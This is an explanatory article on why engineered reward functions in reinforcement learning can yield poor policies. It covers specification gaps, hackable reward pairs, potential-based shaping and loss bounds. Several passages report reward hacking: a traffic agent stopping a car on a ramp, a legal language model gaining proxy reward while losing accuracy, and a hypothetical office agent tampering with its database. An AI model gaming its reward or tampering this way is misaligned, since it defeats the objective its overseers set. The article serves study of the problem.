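# Why engineered reward functions can produce suboptimal policies in deep reinforcement learning

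## Objectives, rewards and learned policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trial and error. After each decision it receives a number, the reward, but nobody tells it which decision was correct. Training adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward. The method became famous through board games and video games, and engineers now apply it to everyday allocation problems, such as assigning files to employees, jobs to machines and green lights to the approaches at a junction.

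In allocation problems, people usually know what they want to improve. An office may want a short mean cycle time, which is the average time from a case's arrival to its completion, including waiting. But the reward is often a separate formula that a designer writes by hand, in the hope that an agent that scores well on it will also shorten the cycle time. *A Rollout-Based Algorithm and Reward Function for Efficient Resource Allocation* (Middelhuis, Bukhsh and colleagues, 2025) calls such formulas engineered rewards and describes them as approximations of the objective. A policy can earn a high reward and still perform badly on the objective itself.

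### A decision problem in formal terms

Suppose an office has one clerk and two waiting cases that arrived at the same moment. One needs 2 hours of work and the other 6, and the clerk cannot interrupt a case once it is started. An engineer who wants an agent to choose the order describes the office as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of sequential decisions. The model has a set of states (which cases are waiting, how much work remains on the current one), a set of actions (start the short case, start the long one, wait), a probability for each move from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects what happens next. Nothing is random in this example, but the model includes probabilities because cases in a real office arrive at unpredictable times and take an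 unpredictable amount of work.

A policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, which is one complete run:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 1 they count in full. In *Learning policies for resource allocation in business processes*, Middelhuis, Lo Bianco and colleagues (2023) tried three values and chose 0.999, which gives a reward 1,000 decisions away about 37 per cent of its full weight. Because the result of any single run depends partly on chance, the goal of training is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

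A value function gives the expected return from a state under a given policy. An action-value function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in that state and following the policy afterwards. Because these values include later rewards, an agent that knew the best policy's action values exactly could act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value in each state, without looking further ahead.

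A small table can hold all the values for two cases, but tables soon become impossible as the number of states grows. In an office with 12 activities, each with a queue of between 0 and 100 cases, the queues alone have about 10²⁴ possible combinations. Deep reinforcement learning therefore replaces the table with a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes in a description of the state and applies what it has learned about one state to similar ones. The network that Middelhuis and colleagues trained in 2025 has two layers of 128 units, and its inputs record which employees are free, which tasks are in progress and how many cases wait at each activity. A network can represent either the policy or the value function. *Deep Learning for Sequential Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2026) and most textbooks class methods that use one network for each as actor–critic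 methods.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used actor–critic training algorithm. The agent runs its current policy for a while, compares each action's outcome with the value function's prediction, and makes the better-than-expected actions more likely. PPO uses each batch of experience several times but clips the updates. Once an action's probability has changed by a set proportion, typically 20 per cent, moving it further in the same direction does not improve the training objective. This makes a single batch unlikely to ruin the policy.

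### Why the reward is not the objective

Nothing in this training procedure refers to mean cycle time. The objective is the quantity people will use to judge the finished policy, and it affects training only to the extent that the designer captured it in the reward.

Suppose the office manager wants a low mean cycle time, and the engineer, reasoning that idle clerks make for slow service, gives the agent 1 point for every hour the clerk works and 0 for every idle hour. With a discount factor of 0.9 per hour, three possible schedules come out like this:

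| Schedule | Cases finish after | Mean cycle time | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short case first | 2 and 8 hours | 5 hours | 5.7 |
| Long case first | 6 and 8 hours | 7 hours | 5.7 |
| Idle for an hour, then short case first | 3 and 9 hours | 6 hours | 5.1 |

Both orders fill eight hours with work, so they earn the same return, although the mean cycle time is 2 hours longer when the long case goes first. More training cannot fix this, because even a perfect value function assigns the two opening actions the same value. The agent's choice between them is therefore arbitrary. In the last row, the reward ranks idling for an hour below starting with the long case, even though idling gives a shorter mean cycle time despite the wasted hour.

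*Ontology-Enhanced Decision-Making for Autonomous Agents in Dynamic and Partially Observable Environments* (2024) uses a reward of this type for a job-shop agent, which receives the average utilisation rate of all the machines. Whether that is a mistake depends on the objective. Much job-shop research aims to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last job finishes. By that measure, the clerk's two orders are equally good (8 hours) and the schedule with the idle hour is worse (9 hours), which is the same ranking the keep-busy reward gives.

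For some objectives, a designer can find an exact reward, meaning one whose values at each step add up to the right total. The most obvious version comes only at the end of an episode, which limits its usefulness. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes it for the makespan as zero at every step except the last, when the agent receives the negative of the makespan. Such a reward is sparse, and learning from it is slow because the agent has only one number with which to tell good decisions from bad ones in an entire run. The simulated offices in the 2025 study by Middelhuis and colleagues handle 2,500 cases per episode, so a single reward at the end would have to account for thousands of choices. Rewarding the agent whenever a case is finished helps only partly. Middelhuis and colleagues point out that in the largest processes of the 2023 study,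 the agent must take at least 11 actions before a case yields any reward.

Designers therefore look for a dense reward, which the agent receives at every step. In job shops, they often base it on the number of waiting jobs or on machine idle time. Even these signals can arrive late. *A Reinforcement Learning Environment For Job-Shop Scheduling* (2021) uses an idle-time reward that correlates clearly with the makespan, but when several jobs can start at the same moment, only the last action is penalized for a resulting gap. *Scalability and Performance Trade-offs Between Q-Learning and Parallel Intensified Simulated Annealing* (2026) uses idle time more cautiously, as a weighted extra term, and keeps the makespan as the main target.

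Sometimes nobody can measure the objective while the system is running, and traffic signal control is the standard example. People want short journeys, but average travel time is hard to obtain outside a simulator, as *Back to Basics* (2021) notes. Even a simulator can supply it only at the end of a run. *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods* (2019) points out that a controller at a junction generally does not know where each car is going. Queues, however, are easy to count. Many designers have used a weighted mixture of queue length, waiting time, delay and the number of signal changes as the reward, but according to *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019), maximising such a mixture is not guaranteed to be equivalent to minimising travel time.

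So the usual motives are respectable ones. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, put them briefly: designers resort to a proxy that they can measure or optimise more easily than the real thing. (Much of the literature uses "proxy reward" for the engineered reward and "true reward" for the objective.)

### Dividing up the loss

When a trained policy disappoints, the reward may be at fault, or the training, or both. A little algebra separates them. Write J(π) for the score of policy π on the objective, with the sign chosen so that higher is better; for cycle times, J is minus the mean. Then

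J(best for J) − J(learned) = [J(best for J) − J(best for reward)] + [J(best for reward) − J(learned)]

The equation only adds and subtracts the same term, so it always holds. It is useful because the two brackets have different causes. The left-hand bracket is the specification gap, the loss that would remain if training found the policy with the highest return. The right-hand bracket is the learning gap, the difference on the objective between that policy and the one training actually found.

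Several policies can tie for the highest return. The clerk's two orders do, so the specification gap is 0 or 2 hours depending on which one the agent adopts, and a cautious designer assumes 2 hours. Both "best" policies must come from the same set, in practice the policies that use only what the agent can observe. Otherwise a loss caused by missing information would look like a fault in the reward.

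No policy can score higher on J than the best policy for J, so the specification gap is never negative, but the learning gap can be. Suppose the engineer, worried that long cases will wait too long, adds a bonus for taking the long case first. That order now has the highest return, and the specification gap is 2 hours. A badly trained agent that still picks the order at random has an expected mean cycle time of 6 hours, against 7 for the policy with the highest return. Its learning gap is (−7) − (−6) = −1 hour, and its total loss is 2 − 1 = 1 hour. Further training will raise its return but double its loss to 2 hours, because the bonus is for the slower order.

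Pan and colleagues produced this effect in simulated traffic. Their agent controlled a few of the cars in a stream merging onto a highway. The objective was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for high average velocity. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop a car on the ramp. The far more numerous cars on the highway then no longer had to slow down, so the average velocity rose, but the average commute lengthened because the car on the ramp was not moving. Of the nine pairs of reward and objective that they built, five led to losses on the objective and four did not, so a stronger optimiser does not necessarily do harm.

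Optimising an imperfect reward function can produce worse policies even when no neural network is involved. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments on small decision problems, such as grids and trees, with randomly drawn pairs of true and proxy rewards. The policies were computed by value iteration, a classical numerical method that uses no network. The researchers then increased the optimisation pressure, which is roughly how strongly a policy favours high-reward actions over random ones. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose at first and later fell. Unreliable training cannot explain that drop, since value iteration solves each problem almost exactly. The percentage deserves less weight, because designers do not choose rewards at random and the drop could be more or less common with the rewards they do choose.

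*Better Call Reward* (2026) gives an example from a language model trained on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of the 476 training steps, the proxy reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088, while accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 0.500 to 0.333. An estimate from 84 examples is noisy, but on a larger set of 320, the fully trained model was 43 percentage points less accurate than the model before training.

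Researchers call this regime overoptimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as one where more proxy reward means strictly less true reward. A rise and fall in true reward is one of several possible patterns. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists others, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. The pattern depends on which behaviours the error in the reward favours.

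A poor final score is therefore hard to interpret. If the learning gap is large and positive, a better algorithm or longer training will improve the policy. If the specification gap is larger, the same changes can make the policy worse, and stopping training early may work better, provided someone is measuring the objective and can tell when to stop. To tell which case they face, engineers need the best policy for the objective and the best policy for the reward, which they can compute exactly only for small problems.

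Neither bracket covers the possibility that J is the wrong measure. If a new 2-hour case reached the clerk every two hours, leaving the 6-hour case until the arrivals stopped would give the lowest mean cycle time, but the person who filed it would not consider that good service. The measurement gap is the difference between the stated objective and what people want from the system. The equation has no term for this gap because nobody has quantified what people want; if they had, they could have used that quantity as J.

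Whether a failure counts as a specification gap or a measurement gap can depend on the stated objective. Pan and colleagues mention recommender systems, whose engineers may care about users' well-being but optimise clicks or watch time. Suppose a platform trains its system on watch time. If it evaluates the system by surveying users about their well-being, any shortfall in well-being is a specification gap, and the surveys will reveal it. If it evaluates the system by watch time, the specification gap is zero by definition. The same shortfall is then a measurement gap, which no test against the stated objective will detect.

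## When a reward agrees with an objective

An agent assigns each case that arrives at an office to one of three clerks. Ada takes 1 hour or 5 hours with equal probability, an average of 3. Ben always takes 4 hours, and Cleo always takes 10. The manager wants a low mean cycle time. The best policy is to choose Ada every time, but a policy may also choose at random, for example by tossing a coin between Ben and Cleo.

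A reward can agree with this objective to three degrees. The strongest is equal returns, meaning that the return in every episode is the objective's value times a fixed positive number, plus a fixed constant. The next is the same ranking of all policies, including random ones. The weakest is the same best policy. The last column gives the strongest degree that each reward below reaches.

| Reward | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Agreement with the objective |
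|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus the minutes taken | −60 or −300 | −240 | −600 | Equal returns |
| Minus the clerk's average hours | −3 | −4 | −10 | Same ranking of all policies |
| Points for the clerk's seniority | 10 | 0 | 5 | Same best policy |

Counting minutes changes only the unit. The reward for average hours is −3 whether Ada takes 1 hour or 5, so its return does not track the cycle time of each case. It still ranks every policy correctly, because the manager judges policies by their mean cycle time. The seniority reward correctly ranks Ada first, but it ranks Cleo above Ben, although she takes 6 hours longer than he does.

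The constant has to be the same for every episode. Adding a fixed amount to the reward at each step changes the return by an amount that depends on the episode's length. Knox notes in *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that this is safe if all possible episodes from a given state have the same length. Suppose an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal, so its return is minus the number of steps taken. If a designer adds 2 points to every step, the agent gains 1 point for each step of delay.

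A reward function can rank outcomes correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. In an example from Knox's lecture, a self-driving car earns 10 for reaching its destination, 0 for staying parked and −50 for crashing, which is the order most people would choose. But a policy that reaches the destination on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which ranks it above staying parked. Few people would agree with that ranking. To rank such policies correctly, a reward function must reflect how much better or worse each outcome is than the others, as well as their order.

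Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if one can be turned into the other using only three kinds of change. The first is multiplication by a positive number. The second moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average, as the reward for average hours does with Ada's 1 and 5 hours. The third is potential-based shaping, a kind of bonus explained below. Together, these changes can only multiply expected returns by a positive number and add a constant that is the same for all policies. A reward that ranks every policy correctly therefore also measures the average differences between them correctly, apart from the scale, and only its returns in single episodes can be wrong.

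Sharing the same best policies is a much weaker condition than ranking all policies the same way. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except one with one state and two actions, has two rewards with the same best policies but different rankings, and they expect the differences to be large in most cases.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Training produces a series of policies whose returns tend to rise, and it may stop well short of the best one. A designer may therefore want to know whether the return can ever rise while the objective falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this the basis of a formal definition. They treat the objective as the expected return of a second, "true" reward. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

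J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there are no such policies, the pair is unhackable. Ties do not count as disagreement, so one reward may separate two policies that the other treats as equal.

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. Suppose first that the robot either cleans a room or does not, which gives eight policies. A proxy that assigns 1 each to the attic and the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is unhackable. Any policy with a higher proxy reward cleans at least one more of those two rooms, so even if it leaves the kitchen dirty, the owner has at least as many clean rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, but leaves the owner with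 one clean room instead of two.

Unequal values can also make a proxy hackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that gives a reward of 1 for each is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy becomes hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

An unhackable proxy can still have a specification gap. The robot that gets no reward for cleaning the kitchen can reach the highest possible return and still leave the kitchen dirty, which gives the owner a value of 2 out of a possible 3. Unhackability guarantees only that increasing the proxy return won't make the outcome worse for the owner.

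Even that guarantee disappears if the robot may act at random. For example, one robot cleans the attic with probability 0.5 and otherwise cleans nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and bedroom gives the first robot 0.5 and the second 0, but the owner values them at 0.5 and 1. The pair of rewards is hackable because the first robot scores higher on the proxy but is worth less to the owner.

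This is an instance of a general theorem by Skalse and colleagues. It applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, in which every state is reachable and the reward depends only on the current step. Over all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the current state), two rewards can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or if one of them gives every policy the same expected return. The theorem makes no other assumption about how actions change the state.

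The reason is geometric. A policy can be represented as a point in a space with one coordinate for each pair of state and action. The coordinate is the average number of times the policy chooses that action in that state, with later visits discounted. The policy's expected return is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. The return is therefore a linear function of position, so policies with equal returns lie on a flat surface.

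If the contours of the two rewards through the same policy cross, they divide the surrounding space into four wedges. In two of these wedges, one return is higher than at the crossing point and the other is lower. When every small change to the policy is available, some policies fall in those wedges, so the pair is hackable. If the contours don't cross, they must coincide. The two returns then rise either in the same direction, which makes their rankings identical, or in opposite directions, which reverses every strict comparison. A pair that includes a constant reward is not hackable, because a constant reward has no contours. In the cleaning example, suppose a robot cleans each room with probability 0.5. Lowering the probability for the attic by 0.1 and raising it for the kitchen by 0.2 reduces the proxy reward by 0.1 and increases the owner's value by 0.1.

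*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same theorem using gradients, the directions in which each return rises fastest. Unless the two gradients point the same way, some small change to the policy improves one return and worsens the other. The proof does not require the return to be linear, so it also covers errors in a simulator. If incorrect transition probabilities make a simulator rank policies differently from reality, it puts some pair of policies in the wrong order, even if the reward is perfect.

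With a finite set of policies, such as all deterministic ones, non-trivial unhackable pairs do exist. Skalse and colleagues prove this by changing a reward gradually until it becomes its own negative. A strict preference must become a tie before it reverses, and at the first tie the altered reward is unhackable but ranks the policies differently from the original. In the robot example, no preference reverses as the payment for the kitchen falls from 1 to 0. At 0, cleaning the kitchen makes no difference to the return, and below 0, the robot loses reward by doing something its owner wants. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small omission in this theorem, which also requires that the policies' visit counts not all lie on one line. If they did, every comparison would become a tie at the same moment.

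Deep reinforcement learning doesn't fit either case exactly. PPO trains policies that choose at random, so the result for deterministic policies does not cover the training process. But a neural network usually has far fewer parameters than a realistic office has states, so it can represent only a small fraction of all possible policies. That fraction does not include every small variation of any one policy, as the theorem requires. For infinite sets without this property, Skalse and colleagues give one example that allows unhackable pairs and one that does not. The gradient argument still applies to the network's parameters. Wherever the gradients of the return and the objective are non-zero and point in different directions, some small adjustment to the parameters raises the return and lowers the objective.

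### Does a designer need the whole ranking?

A fair objection to requiring a correct ranking of every policy is that designers need only one good policy, and a reward that puts two terrible ones in the wrong order does no harm. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes the requirement as "clearly too restrictive", and Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". Their main reservation is that it treats a policy with low proxy reward and high true reward the same as one with high proxy reward and low true reward. A complicated policy of the first kind is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable. But they point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is not going to solve climate change along the way, and an agent training on the proxy is similarly unlikely to come across such a policy.

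The theorem still applies if we exclude bad policies and consider all those whose return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small. It also applies to the set of policies that are almost deterministic. But it proves only that a reversal exists, and the reversal may be tiny. If a reward misranks only policies whose mean cycle times are within a minute of the best, the mistake adds at most a minute to the mean cycle time. Some of Pan and colleagues' experiments also showed that a hackable reward does not always lead to a bad result.

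Several researchers have therefore proposed weaker requirements. Skalse and colleagues suggest counting a reversal only if the true values of the two policies differ by more than a set tolerance. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) guarantees that the best policy for the repaired reward does at least as well as a reference policy under the true reward. If the reference is an office's current policy of sending every case to Ben, the mean cycle time would be no more than 4 hours.

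This guarantee applies only to the best policy for the reward, which training may not find. The seniority reward has no specification gap, because its best policy is to choose Ada. But if the agent fails to learn that Ada is the best choice, the reward leads it to choose Cleo over Ben, and the case takes 10 hours instead of 4.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that two rewards can have the same best policies but rank the other policies very differently. One can construct a reward that keeps the same best policies by assigning any value to each state, then setting the rewards so that the best actions achieve that value and every other action falls short of it by any amount. A disastrous action may therefore score almost as high as the best one, and a harmless second choice may score far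 lower. Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole ranking of policies, because practical algorithms often fail to find the best one.

The objection is right that the theorem does not predict failure. But sharing a best policy with the objective is enough only if the optimiser reliably finds that policy. For deep reinforcement learning, a more sensible requirement is that the reward makes only small errors in ranking the policies that training might plausibly produce. Deciding what counts as small requires numerical bounds on the loss.

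### Sparse rewards and tampering

Misalignment and sparsity are easy to confuse because both can leave an agent with a poor policy. Misalignment causes a specification gap, while sparsity tends to widen the learning gap. In a game without draws, a reward of 1 for winning and 0 otherwise gives the agent no feedback until the game ends. But its expected return equals the probability of winning, so it agrees perfectly with the objective of winning as often as possible. Knox contrasts this kind of reward with one that gives 1 point for every move towards a goal. The agent gets frequent feedback, but it can collect more points by stepping back and approaching again than by reaching the goal.

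Tampering means corrupting the process that produces the reward signal, such as a sensor or the memory where the reward is stored. An office agent with write access to the case database could mark cases as complete when nobody had worked on them. The reward formula, the negative of the cycle time, would still be correct, but the times in the database would be false. In their paper on hackability, Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They consider the boundary imprecise, since a reward function could in principle forbid tampering if the state recorded its effects. An agent that can only choose Ada, Ben or Cleo cannot tamper, but its reward can still be misaligned.

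### Potential-based shaping

Designers often respond to a sparse reward by adding a bonus for apparent progress, a practice called reward shaping. *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal. In their first experiments, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

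*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) reduces the problem to a line of four positions leading to a goal. Each move along the line loses 1 point, the final move to the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. Suppose a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back still loses 1, so each round trip gains 1 point. An agent can therefore earn more by going back and forth for long enough than by reaching the goal.

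Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and when the agent moves from s to s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward. With no discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the change in potential. If the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2 points, but a step back costs 4. A round trip costs 2 points, the same as before the designer added anything.

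The general proof consists of adding up the bonuses in an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything between the two ends cancels, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. After T steps the total is

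γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's policy does not affect the starting state, so −Φ(s₀) does not favour any policy. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the other term shrinks to zero in an endless episode if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. In an episode that ends, it is zero if the final state has a potential of zero. The shaping then changes every policy's expected return by the same amount, so the best policy and the rest of the ranking stay the same. If all episodes start in the same state, each episode's return also changes by the same constant, and a reward that was exact before shaping remains exact.

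A bonus of this form can be positive at every step without making a loop worthwhile. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this point against a common misreading. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the potential is −10 in every state except the final one, where it is 0. Each ordinary step brings a bonus of 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1 point, and the step that ends the episode brings 10. An agent that circles forever gets a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 points, the same as an agent that ends the episode immediately.

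The condition on the final state is easy to violate. If the potential is minus the number of waiting cases, and the simulation stops at closing time with some cases still waiting, the leftover term penalises the queue at that moment. This can favour a policy that clears many short cases just before closing, even if the original reward was meant to encourage something else.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If a bonus does not have the potential form, then for some environment and some original reward, every policy that is optimal with the bonus is suboptimal without it, as *Robusta* (2021) explains. Such a bonus may still be harmless in a given problem, but a designer who uses one needs an argument specific to the environment or the reward.

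Extensions of potential-based shaping need to be checked separately. If the potential depends on the action as well as the state, shaping lowers each action's value by a different amount, and the wrong action may end up with the highest value. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains that the agent must add the potential back to each action's value before choosing. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes a 2015 method for converting any bonus into a potential-based one, which a different group later showed can change the best policy.

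Shaping can help an agent learn. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for some algorithms, it has the same effect as starting with better value estimates. But shaping preserves the faults of the original reward. For example, it would not break the tie that the keep-busy reward leaves between the clerk's two orders, because every schedule starts with the same two cases waiting and ends with none.

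## How small reward errors lead to large losses

An engineered reward may rank a few policies wrongly and still lead to a good one. How much a policy can lose depends partly on the size of the error in the reward. If the engineered reward differs from an exact reward for the objective by at most ε for every state and action, the best policy for the engineered reward cannot be much worse than the best policy for the objective.

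### A bound on the loss

Take any fixed policy and calculate its expected return twice, once with each reward. The rewards differ by at most ε at the first step. Discounting reduces the difference to at most γε at the second step, γ²ε at the third, and so on. The two returns therefore differ by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

Stanford's *CS234 Problem Session 1 Solutions* gives a more general version, the simulation lemma, which also allows for errors in the transition probabilities.

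Now compare the best policy for the engineered reward with the best policy for the objective. The first has at least as high an engineered return as the second. But the engineered reward may overstate the return of the first by up to ε/(1 − γ) and understate the return of the second by the same amount. Hence

loss ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

This bound limits the specification gap but does not cover the learning gap. The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) derive it as a special case of a bound for agents that learn in an imperfect simulator.

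Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2 out of a largest possible return of 10. With γ = 0.999, it is at most 20 out of 1,000. Both limits are 2 per cent of the largest possible return, because a discount factor closer to 1 raises the bound and that return by the same factor. The average loss per step never exceeds 2ε.

In the worst case, the loss comes very close to this limit. For example, an agent might choose once between two jobs that it will then repeat forever, one with a true reward of 1 per step and the other with 0.981. If the engineered reward is 0.01 too low for the first job and 0.01 too high for the second, the agent receives 0.99 for the first and 0.991 for the second. It then picks the worse job and loses 0.019 of true reward per step, just under the limit of 2ε = 0.02.

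Doubling every reward leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but it would make ε large. *Model approximation in MDPs with unbounded per-step cost* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) therefore lets the designer rescale and shift one of the two rewards before comparing them, using whichever scale and shift give the tightest bound.

Bozkurt and colleagues also deal with errors that have no upper limit. If the cost of waiting grows with the queue and the engineered reward is always 1 per cent off, the error grows with the queue too, so no finite ε can bound it. They weight the error by state, so that a state with a high cost may have a larger error. The weighting helps even when the error has an upper limit. In their inventory example, the stock can range from −500 to 500, where negative numbers are unfilled orders, but after a while it stays between −8 and 2. In that range, their bound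 is much tighter than one based on the largest error in any state.

### Errors that are small on average

The bound requires the reward error to be small for every action in every state. In practice, a designer can only check the reward against a set of examples, such as last year's decisions, which gives the average error over those examples.

Suppose the average reward error over the recorded decisions is 0.01. If one state-action pair makes up 1 in 10,000 of the records and the reward is correct everywhere else, the reward for that pair could be too high by 100. An agent that finds a way to repeat that pair will collect the extra 100 at every step.

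In general, if every combination makes up at least a fraction p of the records and the average error is e, then no single error can exceed e/p, and the loss is at most 2e/(p(1 − γ)). A low enough average error therefore guarantees a small loss for a given set of records that contains every combination. But however low the average error is, some sets of records contain a combination so rarely that the bound is too large to be useful. In the office with 10²⁴ possible combinations of queues, a billion recorded decisions would leave almost all states unseen, so p would be zero and the formula would give no limit on the loss.

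Another reason a low average error is weak evidence is that the agent does not visit states in the same proportions as they appear in the records. Training pushes it towards states where the engineered reward is high, including those where the reward is high by mistake. Karwowski and colleagues argue that optimising a policy against a reward learned from human feedback changes the distribution of states, so the reward's accuracy on the training data may not carry over.

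### A three-state example

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) presents a small decision problem in which a modest reward error leads to the worst possible policy. Its three states are called the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. They could represent a firm waiting for an invitation to bid (common state), spending a day preparing the bid (instrumental goal) and winning the contract (terminal goal), before it returns to waiting.

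In each state the agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state (waiting) succeeds only with a small probability, here 0.01 per day. Moving from the means (preparation) always leads to the goal (the contract), and the goal always leads back to the common state. The true rewards are 0 for a day of waiting, −1 for a day of preparation and M = 100 for the contract. Suppose a designer wants to encourage bidding and raises the reward for each day of preparation from −1 to 5, leaving the other rewards unchanged.

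An agent that always moves waits 100 days on average, prepares for one day and spends one day at the goal, so a cycle averages 102 days. Its true reward averages (−1 + 100)/102 = 0.97 per day, and its engineered reward averages (5 + 100)/102 = 1.03 per day.

| Policy | Engineered reward per day | True reward per day |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
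| Stay at the means | 5 | −1 |

The policy that maximizes the engineered reward prepares the same bid forever. No policy can score below −1 on the true reward.

The designer's error is 6, compared with a reward of 100 for the contract. An agent that always moves prepares a bid on only one day in 102, so its mean error is 0.06 per day. The contract is also rare, and adds only about 1 per day to the average reward. The best policy's true average reward is just 1.97 higher than the worst policy's. The bound of 2ε allows a loss of 12 per day, so even the worst policy satisfies it.

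A designer should therefore compare the error with the differences in return that policies can achieve, which the largest reward doesn't reliably indicate. If moving from the common state succeeded half the time, a cycle would take 4 days. Always moving would earn 26.25 per day on the engineered reward, far more than the 5 for staying at the means, and the same error of 6 would do no harm.

The loss also appears all at once. With the original waiting time, staying at the means becomes the best policy under the engineered reward once that reward exceeds 0.99 for a day of preparation. At 0.98, the engineered reward is already wrong by 1.98, but the specification gap is zero. At 1, the gap is 1.97 per day, the largest possible.

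Marklund and colleagues explain this by treating each policy as a point whose coordinates are the fractions of time it spends in each state, as in the proof about hackable rewards. Because no policy can reach the goal often, the points form a very flat triangle. The best policy for a reward is the corner furthest in the reward's direction. The true and engineered rewards here point only about 3 degrees apart, but on a triangle this flat, that is enough to change which corner is furthest.

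### Paying for means

The mistake in the example is common. The designer rewarded a day of preparation as if it were worth having in itself, when it is worth having only because it leads to the contract. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward with value. A state's value here is the long-run advantage of starting from it, assuming the agent then follows the best policy. Preparing a bid has a true reward of −1, but its value is 97 higher than that of waiting, because the contract is one day away.

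A conflated reward is a weighted average of the true reward and the value function, up to scale and a constant. With M = 100 and a probability of 0.01, a weight of just over 2 per cent on value is enough to make the agent stay at the means. The paper's first theorem shows that, in the three-state problem, every policy that is optimal for the conflated reward has an average true reward of −1, however small the weight on value, if M is large enough and the probability of leaving the common state is small enough. For a weight of 10 per cent, the proof requires M above 900 and a probability below about 0.033, which are stricter conditions than the example needs.

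The other two theorems concern programs that infer a reward from people's choices. Suppose people compare pairs of short episodes and tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the program is designed as if they judged only the rewards received so far. If each comparison is between two single steps from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, then with unlimited data the program learns the value function plus a constant as its reward. In the three-state problem, maximising that learned reward gives −1 whenever M exceeds a threshold, about 1.01 when the probability of leaving the common state is 0.01.

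Marklund and colleagues state that their first theorem applies only to their example. They also expect their definition of conflation to be too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact weighted average. They do expect two conditions to carry over: some states have a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and other states have a high value but a reward well below average, and the agent can visit them arbitrarily often.

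Both conditions hold in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that other researchers had trained on a learned reward. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, and the agent would have received no more reward.

Potential-based shaping would avoid this problem. If the firm's agent gained 6 points for starting a bid and lost them when it submitted the bid, it would still lose 1 point for another day of preparation.

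### Nine engineered rewards

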